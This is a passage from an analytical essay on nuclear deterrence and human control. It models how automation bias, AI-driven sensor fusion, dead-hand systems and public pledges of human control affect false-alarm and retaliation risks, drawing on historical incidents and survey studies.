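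The enemy also has to trust that the lock is in use. Bruce Blair claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes that unlocked its Minuteman missiles for launch to eight zeros, and left them that way until 1977, because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorized launches. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. These were different locks from the ones Kennedy ordered for NATO, but if Blair was right, anyone reassured by the Minuteman locks was less safe than he thought.

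### Roger Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, proposed a different safeguard in *Preventing Nuclear War*, a 1981 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He suggested putting the launch codes in a capsule and implanting it next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a butcher's knife. To launch nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with the knife and cut out the capsule.

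Fisher wanted the president to confront one death in person before ordering millions of deaths from a distance. He reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that he "might never push the button."

This objection makes a serious point about deterrence, even though the friends seem to worry more about the president's squeamishness than about the millions of deaths. A coded lock stops people who have no authority to launch, while Fisher's volunteer is meant to make the one person with authority hesitate. If the enemy thought that half of all presidents would be unable to use the knife even after an attack, $v$ would be 0.5. The limit would then be 0.45 for a country with an $r$ of 0.9, and 0.10 for one with an $r$ of 0.2.

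The enemy would benefit too, because he would have less reason to expect a surprise attack from a president who had to kill an innocent man to begin it, and less reason to fear a launch on a doubtful warning. A president might find it much harder to use the knife when the radar could be wrong than after a city had been destroyed. If so, the proposal would raise $w$ more than $v$. But a furious president might also kill the volunteer because of a faulty display, since the knife does not help him determine whether the attack is real.

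The volunteer would also be a weak point. An enemy could assassinate him, or destroy the codes and the president with the same bomb, and each successor would need his own volunteer.

The safeguard would suit deterrence better if it applied only to first use. The president would need the volunteer's codes to launch before any nuclear explosion, but ordinary codes would work once sensors in several places had confirmed an explosion. An enemy considering a first strike would have little reason to hope the president wouldn't retaliate, and would still have less reason to fear being struck first. The country using the safeguard would in practice have to give up launch on warning, which would be acceptable only if its forces and leaders could survive the first explosions.

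### One side's safeguard, or both

Because of the fear multiplier, a country can make its enemy less likely to attack by improving only its own controls. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a basic 2% chance of launching and a $k$ of 0.8. Suppose also that a safeguard halves the basic chance for any country that adopts it and announces it convincingly.

| Who adopts the safeguard | Chance that A launches | Chance that B launches |
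|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only A | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

Even if only A adopts the safeguard, B becomes less dangerous because it has less to fear from A. A therefore has a selfish reason to go first. This supports McNaughton's view that countries need not wait for a treaty to show restraint.

One side's safeguard may achieve nothing if each government has a definite limit beyond which it strikes. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and $x$ is 0.25 for both countries, as in the earlier case, and A announces an override that prevents nearly all of its mistaken launches. B is still as prone to error as before, so A still has a reason to strike first. B can see this, so it still expects an attack from A, though now a deliberate one. If B also announces an override, and each country's $x$ falls to 0.05 while its $v$ rises to 0.3, both can safely wait. If unauthorized launches were the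 main worry, coded locks on both sides would do better still, because they would not make either country's retaliation less certain.

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that cooperating with an enemy in this way was part of a sensible military policy, not a rejection of it. A country could think seriously about its military posture and work with potential enemies to improve it.

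The Security Council debate of 1958 shows why such cooperation is difficult. The Soviet Union withdrew its first draft resolution after a day's debate. The United States then proposed an Arctic inspection zone to guard against surprise attack, an idea that Moscow had belittled the year before, according to *Polar Problems and International Law* (1958). On 2 May, ten members voted for the American proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it (UN Security Council, *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1958). A new Soviet resolution calling on the United States to stop the flights then lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.

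Each government was asking for a measure that would burden the other more. Keeping the bombers at home would have lowered $r$ for the United States, and the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, complained that they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Inspection would have opened part of the secretive Soviet Union to foreign observers while the bombers kept flying. The Soviet representative, Arkady Sobolev, objected that inspection would not remove the danger of a sudden nuclear war.

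Both governments were also trying to impress outside observers. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* had listed among the advantages of an American resolution that it could "seize the initiative" and "dramatize Soviet intransigence". A sincere proposal can also serve those purposes, but an enemy who suspects such motives is less likely to be reassured.

The two countries eventually accepted more equal obligations in the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation or create a risk of war. Neither promised not to retaliate if attacked. But the agreement let each government decide which improvements were necessary, and gave neither a right to inspect the other's controls.

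## Whether a human override still works when AI prepares the decision

Even if the 1971 agreement had allowed inspections, an inspector could have confirmed only that an officer had a way to stop a launch, not whether the officer would ever have good grounds to use it. The officers in earlier sections could compare an alarm with other evidence, such as a radar reading or the number of missiles on the screen. If software gathers and judges that evidence and recommends a response, an officer may have nothing left to compare the alarm with. He can still stop a launch, but $w$, the chance that he does so on a false alarm, may be low.

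### Where AI enters

People use the term AI for two different kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow if-then instructions written by people, and Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations have used them for decades. Neural networks learn patterns from data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a rule-based system decides consistently because it follows the same rules each time, whereas a neural network's decisions are hard to explain because it recognizes patterns differently from a person.

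| Stage | Known by late 2026 | Likely effect on w | Likely effect on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | In use: semi-automatic tracking of possible launches | Uncertain: officers may check the remaining alarms less | Lower, because officers doubt real attacks less |
| Sensor fusion | The Pentagon has announced plans | Lower if it hides the separate readings | Lower |
| Intelligence | In use in conventional war | Higher if it supplies independent evidence | Lower if it confirms real attacks |
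| Option planning | In use in conventional war; some writers want it for nuclear strategy | Lower if the options leave out waiting | Lower, for the same reason |
| Communications | Some use in protecting nuclear networks from hackers | Slightly higher if orders to cancel get through | Little change; it mainly raises r |
| Launch | Proposals only | Zero if nobody can intervene | Zero if nobody can intervene |

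The best evidence is about missile warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave people to interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi adds that AI could spot a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. Such a tool might have caught the chip that replaced zeros with twos in 1980.

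In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp think nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work on nuclear uses continues, and they give the cybersecurity of nuclear command as an example.

Isabelle Williams is more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026. She writes that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, although the wars she cites, in Ukraine and Iran, were conventional. The two accounts are compatible because AI can shape a nuclear decision without anyone installing it in the nuclear command system, if the analysts who brief a president use it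 for all their other work.

Some uses of AI matter little for a human override. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance (repairing equipment before it fails). Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture, matters much more. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

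The officer described earlier cancels a launch unless a ground radar confirms what the satellites report. His $w$ was 0.99 because the radar wrongly confirmed only 1% of false alarms. If a program now merges the two readings, and the same fault corrupts both in one false alarm out of five, his $w$ falls to about 0.79. With one serious false alarm every ten years, the chance of a mistaken war within fifty years rises from about 5% to about 65%, even though he has the same button and training. A display that kept the two readings separate and showed where each came from would avoid some of this increase.

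### How an override can exist only on paper

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used such advice. They reported the experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2023 preprint that was published in a journal in 2024.

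Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds each to identify ten partly hidden aircraft. In most cases, after giving a first answer, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

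Respondents changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Harder rounds, in which respondents could see less, raised the chance of changing an answer on AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by only 1.7 points.

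Changing an answer can improve it, because the advice might be right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good changes from bad ones. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture.

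When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, based on the statistical model. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, but these figures understate the danger because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but I suspect this figure is misleading. Its count of 516 trials for the cadets almost exactly matches the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept his answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice.

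The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, though their training may not be the only reason for it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

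If a duty officer followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did, his $w$ could be no higher than about 0.92. With one false alarm every ten years, the chance of a mistaken war in fifty years would then be at least roughly one in three. He might be more careful than a cadet looking at pictures of aircraft, since millions of lives would be at stake. But the cadets could see the pictures for themselves, while he would see only what computers displayed.

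Better software may make the officer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when the automation is almost always right. Suppose new software removes 90% of false alarms, so that one reaches him every hundred years instead of every ten. If he used to fail to recognize 1% of them as false and now fails to recognize 10%, the country is no safer than before.

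### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

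The Patriot's operators were supposed to catch such mistakes. But Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment may have lost power while seeming to the Tornado's crew to work normally. The missing signal meant that the most obvious check on the computer's judgement appeared to confirm it. The battery was also in "autonomous mode", which FlightGlobal links to its communications equipment, so the operators may have had few other people to ask, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

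Army researchers who studied the incident were careful not to blame the operators too much. Their Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by Widgets Alone*, traces the problem to choices that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and concludes that the crews did what their training and the Patriot's culture had taught them. During the same campaign, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18. We can't estimate $w$ from these cases without also knowing how many friendly aircraft the crews correctly spared. But the cases show that an officer can have the authority to stop a launch and still lack both the evidence and the habit needed to use it.

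An override can also make things worse. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Even an officer who distrusts the computer may have to choose from the options it gives him. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting, and that military AI outside the nuclear forces may also leave less time to decide. If a program ranks three strike plans and doesn't list waiting for more evidence, a president with six minutes may never seriously consider waiting. The language models in Payne's simulated crises never chose accommodation or withdrawal, so they would be poorly suited to preparing such a list.

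### What an enemy may wrongly expect

Automation bias removes an officer's doubts about a warning, but not his reluctance to kill. Suppose an officer believes everything the computer reports, but would refuse to kill millions of people in 26% of cases. He stops 26% of launches on false alarms and 26% of real retaliation, so $w$ and $v$ are equal. His refusals don't distinguish false alarms from real attacks, and an enemy still has some reason to hope he won't retaliate.

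More drill might also remove the pity. Suppose it lowers the real $v$ to 5%, but the enemy government, having read about the human override, still estimates it at 30%. If $r$ is 0.9 and full retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, the enemy government expects to lose 630 by attacking, when the true figure is 855. If it were desperate and stood to gain 700, it would attack, though an accurate account of the override would have led it to expect a net loss and hold back.

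An enemy may instead suspect that the officer can't catch the computer's errors. In the earlier case of a country with vulnerable forces, $r$ was 0.2, and a known override with a $v$ of 0.3 cut the perceived chance of a launch from 25% to 5%. That was below the limit of 14%, so it was safer for the enemy to wait. If he decides that the officer will approve whatever appears on the screen, the chance goes back to 25% while the limit stays at 14%, and he does better to strike. The announced override then weakens the threat without reassuring him.

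Both estimates will also vary from leader to leader. Johnson (2026) argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that leaders who think flexibly in terms of probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. An enemy therefore has to guess about both the software and the person reading its output.

### The case for an American dead hand

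If the officer only repeats what the computer tells him, a government might question whether it needs him. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, proposed an American dead hand in 2019 and restated the case five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They argue that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb a warning and choose a response while also trying to reach a bunker or an aircraft, and that newer weapons are shortening that time. He would never have practised, because presidents don't take part in the exercises, and he might be killed before he could decide.

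Lowther and McGiffin suggest that each new president should go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the response he had chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to one of his choices and authorize the response itself. During a crisis, he could switch to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. Lowther and McGiffin oppose giving control to one all-purpose AI. They want several algorithms of different designs to do each task, with a person stepping in whenever the algorithms produce different results.

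This is a serious answer to the commitment problem. The president commits to retaliating while that commitment can still deter an attack, and nobody has to make the decision again if deterrence fails. The system would also help if an attack killed the leadership. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, but their crews need an order from outside. With the system in place, an enemy would be much less likely to avoid retaliation by killing everyone who could send that order, or by catching a president too shocked to give it.

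The enemy can't see what the president chose, and some presidents might secretly tell the system not to respond, so $v$ would not fall to zero. Britain's letters of last resort have the same complication.

A more serious problem is that automatic mode responds to incoming weapons before any has exploded. Lowther and McGiffin compare their system to Perimeter, but Perimeter waited for explosions and, by the more convincing accounts, left the launch to a crew. Under their system, a false alarm that every algorithm classified as an attack would start a war.

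Requiring the algorithms to agree gives less protection against false alarms if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three algorithms mistakes 1% of false alarms for real attacks, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one false alarm in a million. But the algorithms may share errors if they receive data from the same sensors. If the other two share the first one's mistake a tenth of the time, all three will be wrong about one false alarm in a thousand. The requirement also makes retaliation less automatic. If each algorithm independently recognizes 95% of real attacks, they will disagree about roughly 14% of them, and a person will have to decide, perhaps after the leaders have been killed.

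### Replies to the proposal

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that rule-based systems often fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Neural networks are vulnerable to attackers, who can feed them false data that they misidentify with high confidence, or corrupt the data they learn from. AI has improved greatly since then, but nobody has records of a large nuclear attack to train or test it on. Chatham House also points out that data from a crisis may not resemble data from peacetime.

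Another objection comes from history. Nathan Orlando's 2026 article in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, examines the crucial part human judgement has played in averting the use of nuclear weapons. The false alarms described earlier partly support him. Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, and a programmer might not have thought to include that kind of judgement. But satellite data may have done more than the officers to expose the false alarm of November 1979, and a program could have checked the warning against the same data.

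Some supporters of strong nuclear forces also reject automatic launch. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars might escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. An American dead hand also looks unlikely in the near future, given Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities.

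Russia has a stronger case for such a system. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their second-strike forces. Soviet experts doubted that their country could launch many of its missiles after a full attack, and the retired general Viktor Yesin had a similar worry in 2018. The United States can rely on its submarines, so its main problem is getting an order to them. People can help solve that problem through successors, authority delegated in advance, or a delayed order like the one Winnefeld proposed.

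This could change if AI made submarines easier to find. SIPRI warns that autonomous weapons might threaten second-strike forces, and a frightened American government might then want a dead hand too. But a dead hand can only send an order, which would not help if the enemy had already sunk the submarines.

### Whether a fixed rule could do better than a person

A government could automate a more cautious rule than the one Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Suppose a program always retaliates once it has confirmed nuclear explosions on its country's territory and never launches on a warning alone. The table compares this program with the officer from earlier sections, assuming that waiting for explosions cuts $r$ from 0.9 to 0.7.

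| Who or what decides | Share of false warnings that lead to a launch | Chance of retaliation after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who can cancel (w = 0.99, v = 0.3) | 1% | 63% |
| A program that launches on every warning | 100% | 90% |
| A program that waits for explosions | None | 70% |

An enemy who believed in the cautious program would have less hope of mercy and less fear of a mistaken launch than if the officer made the decision, so the program would come close to the ideal failsafe. A country whose forces could not survive the first explosions would gain much less from it.

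The program's designers would have to decide how many explosions should trigger it. If they chose five, as in Kahn's imaginary machine, an attacker who knew the rule could use four weapons, aimed at the capital and the command centres. If they chose one, an accident or a terrorist's bomb could trigger it. The program would also have to identify who was responsible, possibly within minutes, while a person could wait for an investigation.

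An enemy would also need good reasons to trust the program. He would have to read the code, confirm that the launch computers run that code, and make sure that nobody changes it later. He would also have to rule out a hidden switch and a separate way for leaders to launch. If he were 80% confident of each of these five points, and they were independent, he would be only about 33% confident of all five.

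If the state published a mathematical fingerprint of its code (a short number calculated from the program), inspectors could later check that a file had not changed, but not that the launch computers were using it. For that, they would need access to the computers themselves, which no nuclear state would readily give to its main enemy. Even full access might not reveal how a neural network would behave in an attack, so a program meant to reassure an enemy should use simple written rules.

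Showing an enemy the code would also help him attack it. The program can detect a nuclear strike only through messages from its sensors. A hacker, even one working for neither country, could start a war by sending it false reports of light, shock and radiation. An attacker who blocked the true reports could escape retaliation. A person could look for evidence outside the system, for instance by telephoning the city or turning on the radio, as British submarine captains reportedly did to listen for *Today*.

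The rule might not last either. A president who expected an attack might order programmers to make the system launch on warning, and the enemy would probably not find out in time. Engineers could store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then nobody could correct a dangerous fault without replacing the hardware. If they keep a way to correct it, whoever controls the corrections has an override. Software therefore doesn't remove Kahn's conflict between an inexorable deterrent and a controllable one.

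A lock could enforce the cautious half of the rule without a machine that launches. It would prevent any launch until sensors confirmed an explosion, and people could then decide whether to retaliate. A faulty lock might prevent justified retaliation, but it could not start a war by itself. An enemy would still have trouble checking that the lock was real, but would lose nothing if it was.

### Fail-safe reviews

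The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that account for AI. These are comprehensive, independent, periodic checks of how well a country prevents accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Williams argues that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also thinks it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with events.

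To investigate that concern, reviewers could test $w$ by slipping false alarms into exercises, along with confident but wrong advice from the software, and counting how often officers objected. They could also check whether officers could see the original sensor readings, had time to compare them, and could choose to wait. Proving that $w$ is very high would take hundreds of exercises, but serious weaknesses would show up much sooner. If officers followed wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, thirty exercises would have about a 93% chance of revealing at least one case. Reviewers would have to repeat the exercises after every major software update, since new software can change how officers respond even if their authority stays the same.

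## What public promises of human control do to deterrence

Fail-safe reviews would show a government how its own officers behave. An enemy would not normally see the results, but it can see public promises that humans will control nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects the main promises up to July 2026.

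| Government and date | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control in general |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice before a decision, and carrying it out |
| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same, including decisions to end nuclear use |
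| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order |
| China, November 2025 | Weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Unauthorized use |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
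| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Not specified |

Pakistan has also said that it supports the principle, and France cited its 2022 commitment again in 2026.

In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting the American promise at the White House in mid-2021. Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main nuclear policy statement, partly because the officials had more important things to worry about. McGuire objects when people describe the promise as a ban on AI in nuclear command. He expects AI to be useful throughout the warning system, as long as the president makes the decision to launch.

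The United States worked for a couple of years to get the statement with China, which was much simpler. Christopher Ford (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on it. But Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Scharre and Depp still consider it "a valuable first step" in their War on the Rocks interview.

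### What the words commit a state to

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs their authorization to engage a target. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. The hypothetical officer who can cancel an automatic launch is therefore on the loop, and a state with such a system would be breaking a promise to keep a human in the loop. So the American promise means that a human must authorize a launch. By making it, the United States doesn't announce an override of the kind that worries deterrence theorists or indicate whether the president would retaliate.

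The phrase "initiate and terminate" in the 2022 review comes a little closer to describing an override, because it also covers decisions to end nuclear use. But nobody can recall a missile in flight, so an enemy who has already attacked could at most hope that the president would stop further launches.

The promise is also weaker than it sounds. Daryl Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. An analyst who passes on a program's conclusions without checking them is arguably still a human in the loop for "informing" the president, so the government would have kept its promise even if $w$ was low for the reasons given in the last section.

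The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in slightly different words. The Biden version put a person in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, while the new one simply requires a person for "informing and executing" it. Read strictly, one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. (The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence.)

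Congress's wording states a policy but doesn't ban automatic launch. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced a bill that would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group, suggests such legislation as a way to build confidence with China. A Chinese planner might give a statute more weight than a speech, since a president can't repeal it alone.

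Russia's promise is the hardest to interpret. A leader who switched on an automatic system during a crisis could claim that human judgement had played the "decisive role", and so could the crew in Perimeter's bunker. In December 2024 Russia called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. That objection has some merit, but Russia's own wording is no clearer.

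### Votes at the United Nations

None of these governments supported a similar demand in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carried out those policies.

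The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine votes against. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

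An enemy shouldn't infer from this that they all plan to automate. The resolution notes promises by four of them, but it demands human control over whole command systems rather than over launch decisions, and it also calls for disarmament. The United States seems to have objected to international regulation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American warning against "creating a global governance regime", made about a companion resolution on military AI, and attributes the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook.

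The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. That October, an Indian delegate told its disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Two committee votes that autumn were on other subjects, one on civilian uses of AI and one on Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which passed 150 to 7, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

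The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus document, for the third time in a row. The American, Russian and French statements on human control therefore remain in separate national reports, and no common text defines them. In December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

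### When a promise could weaken deterrence

If the enemy already assumed that a president would decide, promising this doesn't change $v$. The enemy's estimate changes only if he thought that a machine might retaliate. In the invented example below, human decision-makers fail to retaliate 20% of the time, and a machine never fails. During a crisis, the machine has a 20% chance of launching by mistake and the humans have a 1% chance. The forces have a 90% chance of surviving a first strike, and the enemy believes the promise completely.

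| Enemy's earlier estimate that retaliation was automatic | Retaliation he expects, before and after the promise | Mistaken launch he expects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72%, then 72% | 1%, then 1% |
| 10% | 74%, then 72% | 3%, then 1% |
| 50% | 81%, then 72% | 10.5%, then 1% |

A public promise of human control weakens a country's nuclear threat only where it also reassures other countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. If governments believe this about each other, most of them are near the top row, and their promises change very little. Russia may be an exception, because Perimeter has given other countries a reason to wonder whether humans control its launches.

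No known study has measured how any of these promises affects deterrence. The closest evidence comes from surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz, in which automation made a threat more believable to the British public but not to MPs. It is therefore unclear whether these promises would affect officials.

A promise could do more harm if an enemy can kill the leaders early. If there is a 20% chance that an attack leaves nobody able to give an order, the expected 72% chance of retaliation falls to about 58%. An automatic backup could prevent this loss, but the promise rules one out. The state could instead authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower did. This would satisfy most of the wording because those officers are human. The American texts refer to the president's decisions, which would cover a successor and arguably instructions a president had left behind.

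Losing communications causes a similar problem. Perimeter's command rockets were designed to launch missiles directly, without local crews. A state that promises human involvement in every critical step of a launch may need its orders to reach many more people. Britain avoids this problem because each submarine already carries a letter that its captain can act on after losing contact.

A promise of human control also makes the decision-maker's character matter more. If a government's leader had publicly ruled out using nuclear weapons, as Jeremy Corbyn did in opposition, the government might want to automate retaliation, but the promise would prevent it. Most of the damage to deterrence would still come from the leader's known views, since an enemy would expect such a leader to leave an automatic system switched off.

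### North Korea's automatic retaliation

North Korea has announced the opposite policy. Its September 2022 nuclear forces law gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear decisions. But if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan the leadership has set in advance.

One provision makes up for a weakness in the other. If only Kim could order a launch, killing him might prevent retaliation, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. The law is meant to stop attackers from counting on this. For example, an attacker might think that a surprise strike has an 80% chance of killing Kim before he can give an order, and that North Korean forces would succeed 70% of the time if they tried to retaliate. If the law raises his estimate of the chance that they would try without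 Kim from 10% to 30%, his estimate of the overall chance of retaliation rises from about 20% to 31%.

The word "automatically" in the law would cover officers with instructions to fire if they lose contact with Kim, as well as a machine that launches the missiles. A poor country could arrange the first much more easily. Since 2023, North Korean state media have described an integrated nuclear weapons management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger", and in 2024 they reported its use in a rocket drill. These reports don't establish that the system can detect an attack on the leadership or launch anything without a crew.

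In September 2023 North Korea wrote the development of its nuclear forces into its constitution. The amendment made the weapons programme more permanent but did not specify how automatic retaliation would work.

The policy increases the danger of a mistake. The law applies when an attack merely endangers the command system, so a conventional raid, or a communications failure that looked like one, might be enough to trigger it. An enemy who fears this may decide that any attack must destroy every missile at once.

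### Whether anyone can check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that each military closely guards how it is integrating AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds "limited clarity on national positions" despite all the discussion of human control.

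A promise that nobody can check is weak evidence, because a state with a secret automatic system would also have reasons to make it. It might want to reassure its voters and allies, for example. If the enemy thinks there is a 10% chance of such a system, and expects 95% of states without one and 80% of states with one to promise human control, the promise lowers his estimate only to about 8.6%. In the example above, this would reduce the retaliation he expects by about a quarter of a percentage point, and it would barely reassure him.

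Promises may still affect the state that makes them. An American engineer told to connect warning software to a launch system can cite the Nuclear Posture Review and Congress's policy, and an official who leaks the plan can show that the government lied. This could make automation less likely, even if foreign governments never learn why.

Inspections would provide better evidence, but could also help an attacker. To confirm that a person must act before each launch, inspectors would need to trace an order from the leadership to the weapons. They would learn where the command posts are, how many officers must take part, how long each step takes and which communications links have no backup. If an attacker could use this information to reduce the chance of an order getting through from 90% to 60%, the chance of retaliation would fall from 72% to 48%. That loss is far larger than any the promise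 itself caused in the earlier table. Inspectors who watched exercises might also see officers hesitate, which would give their government a better estimate of $v$.

A state could reveal less by letting inspectors examine one spare launch console, away from any real command post. The inspectors could confirm that the console does nothing until two people turn their keys. But they couldn't be sure that the consoles in service worked the same way, or that there was no other way to launch.

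### Making human control operational

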